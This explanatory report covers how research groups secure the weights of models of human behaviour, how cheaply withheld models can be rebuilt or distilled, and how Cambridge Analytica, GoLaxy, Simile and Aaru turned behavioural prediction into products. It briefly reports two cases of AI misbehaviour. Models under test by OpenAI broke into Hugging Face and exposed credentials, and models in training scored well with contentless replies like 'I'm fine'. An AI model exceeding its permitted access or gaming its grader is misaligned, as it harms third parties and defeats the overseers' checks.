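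None of the owners regained effective control of the weights. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) points out that methods for removing a model's safeguards keep improving, so a copy that seems safe when it gets out may not stay safe.

### RAND's security levels

The best-known guide to protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They divide attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and define a security level to match each class. For example, a laboratory at level 3 could probably stop attackers in the first three classes, but not those in the fourth. The examples in the table are imaginary.

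| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A student tries a password that he found in an old email |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | A freelance hacker notices that a department's server is out of date |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | A fraud gang pays a laboratory assistant for a copy |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers | An intelligence agency includes the laboratory in a long list of targets |
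| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations | The agency assigns its best people to this model for years |

RAND wrote the guide mainly for frontier AI companies, whose weights are expensive to produce and could interest any government. The classes are still useful for a university, because they separate attacks that a department can prevent from those it can't. They apply less well to the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, because a person trusted with a copy doesn't have to defeat the owner's security, and the recipient's own security may be much weaker.

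Rescorla notes that a hosted model, which stays on the laboratory's own server, still faces the same danger as any other confidential information on a computer connected to the internet. An attacker who breaks into the system may be able to copy everything on it, including the weights.

### Where a university group would fall

There is little public evidence about how well universities protect AI models specifically, so assigning them a security level requires judgement. A typical group probably reaches level 1, and perhaps level 2 if a competent central team runs its computers. Level 3 is unlikely because it requires protection against insiders, and research groups normally give members free access to the files they work on.

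Most groups train models on a cluster, a set of powerful computers that many departments share. Each user has a private area, but one wrong setting can let everyone on the cluster read a folder. An intruder may need only one user's login to get in. In May 2020, intruders used stolen logins to enter supercomputers at several European research centres, including the national machine at the University of Edinburgh. They seem to have wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but an intruder looking for models could start in the same way.

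The number of accounts matters as well as the strength of each one. Suppose that n accounts can read a model's weights, and each has a probability p of falling into the wrong hands during a year. If these events are independent, the chance of losing at least one account is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each account has a 1% chance per year of exposing the weights, 50 accounts give about a 39% chance of at least one exposure in one year and 78% over three years. Five accounts give about a 5% chance in one year. The 1% is an assumption, but it's worth closing students' accounts when they finish a project, because an unused account adds risk without helping anyone's research.

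Personal laptops are harder to manage because a university may not know what is on them. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model the size of Chiron takes up 70 gigabytes, and compressing it to half a byte per weight reduces this to about 18. A student could keep either version on an ordinary laptop and then lose the laptop.

A fine-tuned add-on is far smaller than the whole model. One the size of Centaur's, with roughly 105 million weights, would take up about 210 megabytes. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a thief would need about an hour and a half to copy the whole 70-gigabyte model, but only 17 seconds to copy the add-on. A large AI company can look for unusually big transfers leaving its network, but this method would hardly help a university spot a file no bigger than a short video.

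Another weakness is the access token, a long string of characters that a program uses in place of a password, for example to download a private model from Hugging Face. Researchers sometimes paste a token into their code and later publish the code, much as the login for myPersonality ended up on GitHub. In 2023, the security company Lasso found more than 1,500 valid Hugging Face tokens exposed publicly, including some that could change the files for Llama 2. The remedy is to give each token as few permissions as possible, make it expire and cancel it when somebody leaves the group.

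Level 3 would not be worth the effort for most research groups. A group that plans to publish its weights gains little by hiding them for a few months, and strict controls would make it harder for students and visitors to work. It would do better to focus on protecting participants' records, which it should never publish. Level 3 is easier to justify if a group withholds a model because it could be dangerous, since one careless person with a copy could expose the public to that danger.

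### When many laboratories use the same host

Many research groups share models through Hugging Face, which also lets them keep files private or restrict who may download them. This saves each university from running its own service, and a specialist company can probably defend its systems better than a small department. But one break-in can affect otherwise unrelated laboratories.

Models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The reported losses did not include model weights. Until their owners cancel them, the exposed credentials may open private files on the site, and sometimes on other sites where the owners have used the same password.

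For an openly released model, the greater danger is that an intruder will change it. Somebody who controlled the laboratory's account could replace a model that estimates depression from patients' writing with one that gives lower scores to people who write in a certain dialect. A clinic that downloaded the altered model might not notice for months. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that attackers already put malicious software into AI components that developers are quick to trust.

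Laboratories can make such changes easier to detect by publishing a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If even one weight changes, the code will almost certainly be different. They have to publish the checksum somewhere other than the hosting site, such as in the paper, because an intruder who can replace the model there could also replace the checksum.

Spreading models over many smaller sites would limit the damage from any one breach, but it would also make leaked copies harder to remove. Meta could get LLaMA taken down from the most popular places by asking two companies. With hundreds of independent hosts, Meta would have had to find each copy and persuade each owner to remove it, including some in countries where an American copyright notice has little legal force.

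## Rebuilding a withheld model from its publication

A laboratory can keep a model's weights secure and still publish a paper explaining how it made them. A reader can then try to build a similar model by applying the paper's method to an open-weight model such as Qwen or Llama. The reader only has to find the data and pay for the computing.

### How long OpenAI could withhold GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and described its design in a paper. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, a process it called a staged release.

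Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size in August. WIRED reported that they used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. OpenAI had kept its training data private, but its paper explained that the company had collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. Gokaslan and Cohen used the same rule to assemble a substitute. They also adapted the code of Grover, a model that researchers in Seattle had built to write and detect fake news.

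So the full model went only about six months without a public equivalent. OpenAI spent that time studying possible misuse with outside partners, and said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That finding doesn't settle whether the caution was necessary, because the larger versions had not been available for long.

Repeating the work has since become much cheaper. In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trained a model of GPT-2's size in 24 hours on eight H100 processors for $672.

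### What training costs now

The cost of a training run is

processors × hours × hourly price

The estimates below assume rental prices of $2 an hour for Nvidia's A100 processor and $3 an hour for the newer H100. They are rough, because prices change often and Karpathy's bill works out to $3.50 an hour for each H100.

Centaur, the model of choices in psychology experiments, is the easiest to rebuild. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper, reports that training took about five days on one A100. At $2 per GPU-hour, those 120 hours would cost about $240.

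For OdysSim, the Carnegie Mellon model, Zhou and colleagues report the hardware and the number of steps but not the hours. Midtraining took 4,500 steps on one machine with eight H100s and covered 10 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training needs six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which for 8 billion weights gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations

An H100 running at about 40% of its maximum speed does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so one processor would take 333 hours and eight would take about 42. This would cost $1,000, or $2,000 if the processors ran half as efficiently.

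The later stages probably cost more. The team trained 23 specialists, each for 200 steps by default and up to 500 for tasks that improved slowly. If all eight tasks they name as slow took 500 steps, the total is 7,000, and each minute a step takes adds about $2,800. There was also a fee for the commercial model that graded many of the answers. Merging the specialists took only another 500 steps.

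| Model | Processors | Hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 1 A100 | 120 (reported) | $240 |
| OdysSim, midtraining | 8 H100s | 42 (estimated) | $1,000 |
| OdysSim, specialists | 8 H100s | 117 to 583 (if a step takes one to five minutes) | $2,800 to $14,000 |
| Chiron | 4 A100s | 102 (if each of about 73,700 steps takes five seconds) | $800 |

Someone rebuilding the model for a narrow purpose might be able to skip midtraining on 10 billion tokens. When Zhou and colleagues applied only the later stages to the ordinary chat version of Qwen3, the model averaged 66.0 on their 23 tests, compared with 64.6 for the full recipe. The later stages trained directly for those tests, so midtraining may still help with other tasks.

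The table covers only one successful run of each model. The original researchers also paid for salaries and failed attempts, but someone rebuilding a model from a good paper can avoid many of those failures. For example, Zhou and colleagues explain that training one model on all the tasks at once worked poorly, as did averaging the specialists' weights. They also found that some models learned to score well with replies such as "I'm fine", which contained nothing the grader could mark as wrong, and they describe how they changed the scoring to prevent this. Ye and colleagues print the full instructions they gave other language models for writing and comparing Chiron's synthetic stories.

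### Rebuilding Centaur

Outsiders have already rebuilt Centaur using data its makers published. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, the collection of experiments used to train Centaur. Each model took between 3 and 49 hours to train on one A100, which would cost $6 to $98 at an assumed $2 per hour.

A version with 0.6 billion weights did as well on participants left out of training as Oh and Gobet's own reproduction of the 70-billion-weight original. The comparison slightly favours the small model, which had a larger adapter and higher-precision base weights. The small model would take up only about 1.2 gigabytes, small enough for a phone.

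The small copies were much worse at unfamiliar tasks. On 18 experiments outside the training data, the eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely gave people's actual choices an average probability of between 36% and 45%, and larger models did better. (These percentages are converted from log-likelihoods.) Only three of the fourteen models beat an unmodified Qwen model with 14 billion weights, which scored 42%. A small copy can therefore match the original on its published tests and still be a poor substitute in new situations, which a hostile user would probably care about most.

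*Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes another rebuilt version, made from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and then trained further to model individuals' decisions across different tasks. This is a step towards capturing the individual differences that Centaur mostly leaves out.

### Which data are hard to replace

If computing is cheap and the method is public, a laboratory's private data might still protect its model. Ye and colleagues doubt that this protection is very strong, because Chiron's results suggest that a model does not need raw experimental data. Whether they are right depends on what the model has to predict.

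The data on people's choices in laboratory tasks are public, and someone rebuilding a model would not need all of them. Oh and Gobet trained their 14-billion-weight model on different fractions of the participants, always keeping all 160 experiments. Before training, the model assigned an average probability of 52% to the choices people made. This rose to 60% after training on all the participants, and to 57% after training on a sixteenth of them, about 3,400 people. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore required only as many people as a well-funded group could recruit itself. They did not test how much accuracy a model loses when trained on fewer kinds of experiment, which may matter more than having fewer participants.

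Predicting a group's reaction to an experiment doesn't seem to require private data either. Chiron's virtual respondents came from published statistics and from chatbot answers that another research team had released. Its average error in predicting effect sizes was still less than a third of the unmodified Qwen model's.

Inferring traits from writing is harder, because writing paired with questionnaires is scarce. Even with synthetic stories to fill the gaps, Chiron's training raised the average correlation with self-reports only from 0.332 to 0.390. For agreeableness, Chiron did worse than all four models that Ye and colleagues compared it with. A laboratory with a large private collection, such as the posts from 150,000 people in the myPersonality database, could probably build a model that readers of its paper would struggle to match.

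Data on persuasion are also scarce, since a useful record has to include both what somebody read and how their opinion or behaviour changed. OdysSim's public training data include two sets directly about persuasion, one covering requests for charitable donations and the other arguments on a Reddit forum, but together they have fewer than 8,000 records. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their predictor of opinion change on 56,283 conversations. If participants were paid $2 per conversation, collecting as many would cost a copier about $113,000, far more than the training runs in the table cost.

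### Learning from another model's answers

Someone who lacks data can sometimes use distillation instead, training a new model on an existing model's answers. Distilling a company's own models is ordinary practice, but most leading companies forbid customers from using the technique to build competing models.

Stanford's Alpaca made the practice famous in March 2023. Its makers used one of OpenAI's commercial models to produce 52,000 examples of instructions and responses for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on these examples in three hours, for less than $100. They withdrew their public demonstration after about a week, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. The data and code stayed public, and within weeks a programmer had published a version that people could train on one consumer graphics card.

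Alpaca seemed more similar to the model it imitated than it was. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found that such imitations picked up ChatGPT's confident style but little of its factual accuracy, and improved mainly on tasks that the copied answers covered well. This is less reassuring for a laboratory with a behaviour model, because someone copying it may want it for a single task, which the copied answers could cover well.

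Such attempts have since become much larger. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The same month, Google reported that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to copy its reasoning. These figures come from the companies themselves and cover only the activity they detected.

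Copying a narrow behaviour model would probably take far fewer answers. Zhou and colleagues merged their own specialist models by distillation, and 58,702 selected examples were enough to pass on much of what the specialists had learned, though the merged model was generally weaker than the best specialist at each task. A university that offered hosted access might find it difficult to notice copying on this scale, because an honest researcher simulating a large survey could easily request as many answers.

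Ordinary chatbots are less useful teachers for this purpose because the people they simulate agree with one another too much, and a model trained on their uncorrected answers would tend to have the same fault. A hosted model that reproduces the real spread of human answers would therefore be more attractive to copy than a better-known chatbot.

### Whether to publish the method

If readers can rebuild a model, withholding its weights while publishing everything else may achieve little. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe discuss when to withhold the research as well. They argue that AI researchers can't assume, as computer-security researchers often can, that publishing helps defenders more than attackers. Which side benefits more depends on whether attackers would have learned the method anyway, whether they have the skill to use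 it, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to get people to adopt it.

Supporters of openness reply that secrecy also weakens defenders and critics. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" found that Grover was the best detector of its own fake news, which was a reason to release the model.

Researchers could check a criticism of Centaur only because they had the data and could train or run the models themselves. Two teams had reported that the model kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions from an experiment, or left only the participant's earlier choices. This suggested that it was exploiting patterns in the choices without understanding the task. Oh and Gobet repeated the test on 27 experiments, compared with four for each earlier team. Removing the instructions again lowered accuracy only a little, but hiding what participants had seen and the feedback they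 had received made the models perform worse than chance, so the earlier criticism was partly right.

The case for publishing a model of basic cognition is strong. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that people could misuse models that predict choices, but think that training on abstract laboratory tasks limits the danger. A fraudster would gain little from knowing which of two slot machines somebody will try next. The data are also already public, so a new paper adds little to what an attacker could learn. This judgement would need revisiting if a later version could predict how particular people behave outside the laboratory.

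A model of persuasion differs on nearly every point that Shevlane and Dafoe raise. Political consultants and fraudsters could use it directly, some of them already employ people with the necessary skills, and no patch makes the public harder to persuade. But the general method of using a predictor to choose among many drafts is already widely known, so keeping it out of a paper would inconvenience other scientists more than it would a determined campaign.

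It makes more sense to publish the design and results of a persuasion study and withhold the trained predictor and the individual conversations. Critics can find important flaws from the design alone. Dean Eckles and other critics of Sandra Matz's Facebook study did not need anyone's personal record to find its main weakness. Some errors, such as mislabelled conversations, would be invisible without the data, so at least a few independent researchers should be able to check it. A campaign with $113,000 could collect its own conversations, so withholding them would mainly stop people with less money.

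## Research groups that became companies or state contractors

In 2014 Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, tried to obtain a private collection of personality data from a researcher at the University of Cambridge. When he refused, the company paid another Cambridge researcher to collect new data and do similar work with it. This was possible because a published paper already described the method.

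### What Facebook likes reveal

Facebook users can "like" a page to show that they approve of a band, a brand or a politician. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used these likes to infer things that people might have preferred to keep private. Their data came from 58,466 American volunteers who had used the myPersonality app and liked an average of 170 pages each.

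The researchers made a table with a row for each person, a column for each of 55,814 pages, and a 1 wherever a person had liked a page. A standard technique called singular-value decomposition then reduced the columns to 100 components, each of which is a pattern of pages that the same people tend to like. For example, somebody who likes several country singers might score high on a component that also includes pick-up trucks, even if she has never liked a page about trucks. The model predicts a trait from a weighted sum of these scores:

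trait = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

C₁ to C₁₀₀ are the person's scores on the components. The researchers fitted α and the weights β to data from people who had taken the relevant test or stated the answer on their profile. For questions with two possible answers, they used a version of the formula that gives a probability. They always tested the model on people left out of its training.

| What the model inferred from likes | Accuracy |
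|---|---|
| African American or white | 95% of pairs |
| Male or female | 93% of pairs |
| Gay or straight, men | 88% of pairs |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% of pairs |
| Gay or straight, women | 75% of pairs |
| Whether the person's parents separated before the person was 21 | 60% of pairs |
| Age | correlation of 0.75 |
| Openness to experience | correlation of 0.43 |
| Extraversion | correlation of 0.40 |
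| Intelligence | correlation of 0.39 |
| The other three main personality traits | correlations of up to 0.30 |

Given one gay man and one straight man, the model can tell which is which 88% of the time, but this does not mean that 88% of the men it labels as gay are gay. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay. If somebody applied the model to 10,000 similar men and set it to identify half of the gay ones, it would correctly label about 215 gay men and wrongly label about 460 straight men, assuming the scores follow bell curves. Kosinski and his co-authors warned that such predictions could endanger someone's freedom or life even when they were wrong.

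Personality was much harder to infer than party or ethnicity. For openness, predictions from likes had a correlation of 0.43 with questionnaire scores, close to the 0.50 between people's scores on two attempts at the questionnaire, so the researchers called likes roughly as informative as the test. But the test had only 20 questions for five traits, which makes it a low standard. A later review, cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found similar accuracy, with average correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between the five traits and predictions from social media. Chiron's average of 0.390 from people's writing is in the same range.

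The characteristics that were easiest to infer were the least useful to a political campaign, because American voter records often already list a person's party. Personality scores would have been new information, but they were weak.

Kosinski and colleagues also warned that companies and governments could apply the method to many people without their consent or knowledge. In the same paper, they suggested that insurance advertisements could stress security to anxious people and possible threats to calm ones. A political consultancy could see a business opportunity in this.

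### How the method reached Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica learned of this research in late 2013 or early 2014, according to Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, a 2019 ruling by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The company belonged to the British group SCL and wanted to sell voter profiling to American campaigns. It did not contest the FTC's case, so the FTC accepted its own lawyers' account of the facts without a hearing.

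Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge, gives the supplier's account in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018). He says he met Christopher Wylie, who represented SCL, through a doctoral student and introduced him to David Stillwell. Wylie asked Stillwell for the myPersonality data. Stillwell considered this for a few months and then refused, because he had told his users that the data were for academic purposes.

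By Kogan's account, he, Stillwell and Michal Kosinski then offered to make personality predictions for SCL instead. Stillwell and Kosinski already had a model, but SCL thought the $500,000 they asked for was too much for something commercially unproven. Kogan ended up both collecting the data and doing the modelling.

Kogan also had an app with access to data about its users' friends, which new apps could no longer get. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it was ending this access, immediately for new apps and after a year for existing ones. Kogan had made his app for his university laboratory, and between 5,000 and 15,000 research participants had used it. Phillips concludes that its older permissions made Kogan an appealing partner. In May, Kogan asked Facebook for extended access for research. Facebook refused but let the app keep running for the rest of the year, as ICO (2020) explained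 in a letter to Parliament.

On 29 May Kogan registered a company, Global Science Research (GSR), which he had founded with another Cambridge psychologist. Six days later it signed a contract with SCL. GSR renamed the app and removed references to the university and academic use from the app's terms. The new terms allowed GSR to sell people's data and use it for any purpose. Kogan says that Wylie, who represented SCL, supplied these terms and was his only source of advice about data law.

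A survey firm paid Americans three or four dollars each to answer questions and let the app read their Facebook data. Kogan trained a model on the participants' answers and likes, then used it to score their friends, who had answered no questions. He generally treated a score as reliable only if the person had liked at least 10 pages. GSR and SCL then matched these people to voter records by name, date of birth and location.

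About half of the participants at first refused to let the app read their data. The survey then promised that the app would not download their names or anything else that could identify them. The app did collect their Facebook user IDs, which lead to their profiles. The FTC ruled that the promise was deceptive when it issued its order against the company.

About 300,000 people worldwide used the app. Facebook estimated that the app had collected data about as many as 87 million people, or roughly 290 per user. Cambridge Analytica received profiles of about 30 million of them, all in the United States. Kogan puts the survey fees at about $800,000, which is less than three cents per profile. SCL later paid GSR another £230,000 for data covering the states that the first contract left out.

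Cambridge Analytica got the idea from published research, and Kogan reproduced that research with new participants, so the work did not require the myPersonality data. The ICO also found evidence that SCL discussed repeating the survey itself in 2015 to train its own models without Kogan.

The sources disagree on what Cambridge Analytica received. Phillips finds that in 2015 GSR handed over the Facebook data used to train the model. Kogan says that SCL never had the full set of likes, only whether each person had liked any of about 500 pages it had chosen. The company's records from September 2015 list 570 data points about likes for each of 30 million people. This supports Kogan's account of the friends' data but doesn't settle what happened to the participants' data. Kogan says he gave the full likes of American users to Eunoia, Wylie's company, which later failed to provide the data it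 had promised in return.

### How well Cambridge Analytica's models worked

Cambridge Analytica advertised that it had more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. Wylie told journalists in 2018 that the company had built models to target people's "inner demons". Both the advertising and Wylie's accusation made the company sound unusually powerful.

The ICO examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and found that the company's methods were ordinary. The company mostly used free software libraries to test standard machine-learning models, and kept whichever predicted best. The models had some success with people whose data they were trained on, but the ICO thought their accuracy for anyone else was "likely much lower". Some of the company's staff also doubted the predictions and worried that its public statements went too far.

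The ICO thought the figure of 5,000 data points might be an exaggeration. It listed some of the data sets the company had in September 2015, and a person who appeared in all the main ones would have had about 4,100 data points. The largest share was commercial information about consumers. Only 10 of the data points were psychological, and the company had those for 30 million people. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that personality scores were a small addition to a conventional marketing database.

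Kogan calls the scores highly inaccurate. He estimates that they were right about all five traits for 1% of people and wrong about all five for 6%. If errors on different traits were unrelated, each score would have been right about 40% of the time. He says the scores were better than random guesses but worse than assuming everybody was average. Guernsey Press' *Facebook data in Cambridge Analytica row ‘highly inaccurate’, says academic* (2018) reports that he told MPs that calling the data accurate was "scientifically ridiculous".

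But scores can be worse than the average in this sense and still be useful for targeting. If r is the correlation between predicted and real scores, and both have the same standard deviation σ, the average squared error is

2(1 − r)σ²

Assuming that everybody is average gives an error of σ², so any prediction with a correlation below 0.5 does worse. With a correlation of 0.4, the error is 1.2σ². Those predictions would still tend to rank anxious people above calm ones, whereas assuming that everybody is average gives no ranking. A campaign needs only the ranking to send an advertisement to the most anxious tenth of voters.

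Kogan (2018), in *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan*, told American senators that the data had almost no chance of helping a campaign. His better argument is that Facebook already sold tools for choosing an audience, which he thought worked better than his scores. He had an obvious interest in playing down what he had supplied. Phillips records that the company told Kogan its clients were very pleased, but this is also weak evidence, since a company may pass on praise to keep a supplier.

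The ICO understood that campaigns had used at least some of the data, and suspected that they had done so in the 2016 presidential election, but could not trace specific GSR data to a specific part of a campaign. It concluded that GSR's data could not have been used in Britain's referendum on leaving the EU, because the data shared with the company were about American voters. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) criticises the press and supporters of Brexit for treating the letter as clearing everyone of wrongdoing, when it answered only a limited set of questions. The letter did not clear Cambridge Analytica. The ICO said that the company's handling of data would probably have led to further action against it if it had stayed in business.

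The case is strong evidence that a published method can give a political firm access to millions of people's data, but it provides little evidence that personality targeting wins elections.

### GoLaxy and the Chinese Academy of Sciences

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that analyses public opinion and, according to its internal documents, also tries to change it. Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) traces the company to a software laboratory at the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology. GoLaxy's chairman, Cheng Xueqi, is also the institute's deputy director and runs a laboratory for network data science.

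The institute has many companies whose purpose is to turn its research into products, so in this case nobody had to take research out of a laboratory against its owner's wishes. The chairman of Zhongke Wenge, another Academy company in the same business, said that researchers held shares to encourage their entrepreneurial enthusiasm.

Outsiders know about GoLaxy's work mainly because of a leak. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes how a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of Chinese documents in April 2025. Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who reads Chinese, was very sceptical at first. Goldstein and Benson later released the papers in an online archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the source was apparently an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions.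 Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

GoLaxy wrote that it had profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, more than 2,000 American public figures, and 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of President Trump. The documents do not show how detailed these profiles were or what the company did with them. Profiles that predicted which argument would sway each politician would be closer to a model of human behaviour than a list of published opinions, which would be ordinary research for a lobbyist.

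GoLaxy also described a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, which was supposed to follow political debates, choose targets and quickly produce suitable content. The table uses details from The New York Times to separate what GoLaxy reportedly did from what it only proposed.

| Subject | What the documents describe | What is known about the result |
|---|---|---|
| China's pandemic policy | GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of the government | It seems to have made little difference |
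| Hong Kong's 2020 security law | GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread posts that played down opposition to the law | The effect is unclear |
| Taiwan's 2024 election | In December 2023 GoLaxy recommended messages that it or others could use to exploit divisions | It is unclear whether GoLaxy used GoPro to write or send any |
| American politics | GoLaxy collected profiles | Former US officials saw no evidence of an influence campaign by the company |

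Defense One counts Taiwan among the places where GoLaxy launched campaigns. The recommendations from December 2023 are weaker evidence because they show planning, not what anyone sent to voters.

GoLaxy denied building a bot network or a psychological profiling system, and said it had done no work related to Hong Kong or to elections. It also said it was independent of any government agency. That is hard to reconcile with its chairman's post at a state institute, or with its website's references to national security work, which it began to remove after The New York Times asked for comment. Its statement that it mainly uses public data is more plausible, but doesn't rule out profiling, since Kosinski and his colleagues inferred personal traits from data no more private than Facebook likes.

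Former American officials confirmed to the newspaper that GoLaxy had worked with Chinese intelligence agencies. However, the claims about what GoLaxy could do come from the company itself, which had reason to exaggerate, as Cambridge Analytica did.

### What researchers learned about GoLaxy in 2026

GoLaxy looks less advanced in more recent research than in the first reports. In 2025 Benson and Goldstein called such AI propaganda operational and sophisticated. Ohlberg, who studied Chinese procurement records and company websites as well as the leak, reports that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Systems that work without human operators were mostly still in testing. GoLaxy had trouble creating fake people on Facebook and was short of money.

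The company's attempts to avoid detection also slowed its work. Each fake person posts from one device, through a stable internet address and at hours that suit one time zone. This looks more natural than thousands of accounts posting at once, but somebody still has to maintain every account, even if a model predicts which message will work.

Ohlberg also found that GoLaxy is one of many companies in a large market. Since 2016 the Chinese government has required its offices at all levels to respond promptly when public anger builds online, so even hospitals and tax offices pay for monitoring. Most of this business is domestic, and it gives companies a steady income and experience predicting which complaints will spread, whether or not their foreign campaigns succeed.

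*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes Geedge Networks, a second company that came out of the Academy. Geedge sells equipment for censoring and monitoring the internet, and has exported it to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. In leaked notes, its research teams discuss using language models to build profiles of people the company considered "harmful" from their locations, contacts and browsing, in order to anticipate what they would do next and with whom.

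The notes concern research, and the accuracy of any resulting predictions is unknown. Benson and Goldstein point out that an inaccurate system can still do harm, because the police may question or detain someone it wrongly flags.

Geedge's researchers complained in 2024 about a shortage of graphics processors and moved towards simpler methods. Benson and Goldstein conclude that American export controls slowed this work, and they call for stricter ones. The timing fits their conclusion, although growing demand from other Chinese companies also made processors scarce. Controls are more likely to limit how many people a state can monitor than whether it can build a behaviour model. Geedge had Nvidia A800s, a slightly restricted version of the A100, and Centaur took only five days to train on a single A100.

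### Simile

Simile, a company in Palo Alto, grew out of the Stanford research on simulated people. Its founders include Joon Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, who worked on the interview-based agents. Observer, an American news site, reports that Simile announced $100 million in funding in February 2026 from investors including Andrej Karpathy and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. In July it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). By comparison, The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) puts GoLaxy's 2022 valuation at $44.2 million.

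Simile's customers use its simulated people, which it calls agentic twins, in place of some surveys and focus groups. CVS Health, an American pharmacy and health company, used 400,000 of them in autumn 2025 to look for ways to get patients to take their medicine. Gallup uses Simile's platform to build digital polling panels. Other customers want to predict the course of a lawsuit or the questions that financial analysts will ask.

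These uses are lawful, and some could do a lot of good. A better reminder from CVS may help patients who forget their tablets, and the company can test ideas on software and discard the bad ones before they reach patients. CVS also earns more when people collect their prescriptions, but that doesn't make the research a misuse.

It is harder to tell how well the product works. Simile claims 85% to 99% accuracy, but always guessing the most common answer would have scored 75% in the founders' study, after adjusting for inconsistency in people's answers. Park has also said Simile predicts about 80% of the questions analysts ask after a company reports its results, but many of these are probably routine questions about sales and costs.

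Having many twins does not guarantee accuracy either. If 400,000 randomly chosen people answered a yes-or-no question, the margin of error would be less than 0.2 percentage points. But simulated people can all share the same mistake, and adding more of them does not correct it. Another million twins in Pew's simulation would probably have left its errors about as large. Pew did not test Simile's system, which may do better.

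Simile's clearest safeguard is consent. Observer reports that Simile's models use data from hundreds of thousands of people who signed up for its studies. *Startups Target the Tricky Task of Making AI Seem More Human* (Renbarger, 2026) reports that the company also trained on recorded conversations and business meetings, and on journal articles about experiments. People who agree to have a meeting recorded have not necessarily agreed to help train a model of human behaviour, so this safeguard depends on what they were told.

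Simile could use its founders' knowledge and published methods commercially, but it needed other people's data because Stanford kept the original interviews. Kogan's move into business was much less cleanly separated from his research, because he took a research app with him, along with the access Facebook had given it.

### Aaru

Aaru sells a similar service but has different origins and methods. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* ("AI begins to predict humans", 2026) says Aaru's founders were born after 2000. Simile starts with detailed data on individuals, while Aaru quickly generates whole populations from public and licensed data and focuses on group behaviour. According to Renbarger, much of Aaru's data comes from customer service calls and other recorded conversations. Investors valued the company at nearly $1 billion in December 2025.

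Licensing protects the company that owns the recordings more than it protects the callers. A woman who rings her bank about a lost card may hear that it records calls for training, and will probably assume that this means training its staff. She is unlikely to be harmed if Aaru uses her call as one of millions to simulate bank customers, but unlike Simile's volunteers, she does not know that she is taking part in research.

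Aaru has done better at reproducing a survey than at predicting an event. It repeated a complex survey by the accounting firm EY in one day, and its results closely matched the original, but its forecast of the 2024 American election was wrong. Neither result proves whether the method works, because ordinary polls also miss close elections, and a company can choose which successful tests to publicise. The model may also have learned about the EY survey's subject from earlier surveys of the same kind.

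Huxiu reports that the industry has no common standard for checking such simulations. A customer can compare a prediction with its own sales, but outsiders rarely see the result.

### Consent, customers and scrutiny

Cambridge Analytica, GoLaxy, Simile and Aaru all wanted to predict how people would behave, and the first three relied on academic research to do it. They differed much more in how they got their data and who could check their work.

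| Company | Consent | Change of purpose | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Participants agreed to broad terms but received a false promise. Nobody asked their friends | Kogan turned an academic app into a commercial one | Journalists and regulators investigated after the sale |
| GoLaxy | It gathered social-media posts and user data, with no sign that it asked anyone | State research became a product for state customers, as the institute intended | An apparent leak by an employee |
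| Simile | People signed up for its studies. It also used recorded conversations | Stanford's methods became a product, but Stanford kept the interviews | Its founders published their academic work. The company's accuracy figures are its own |
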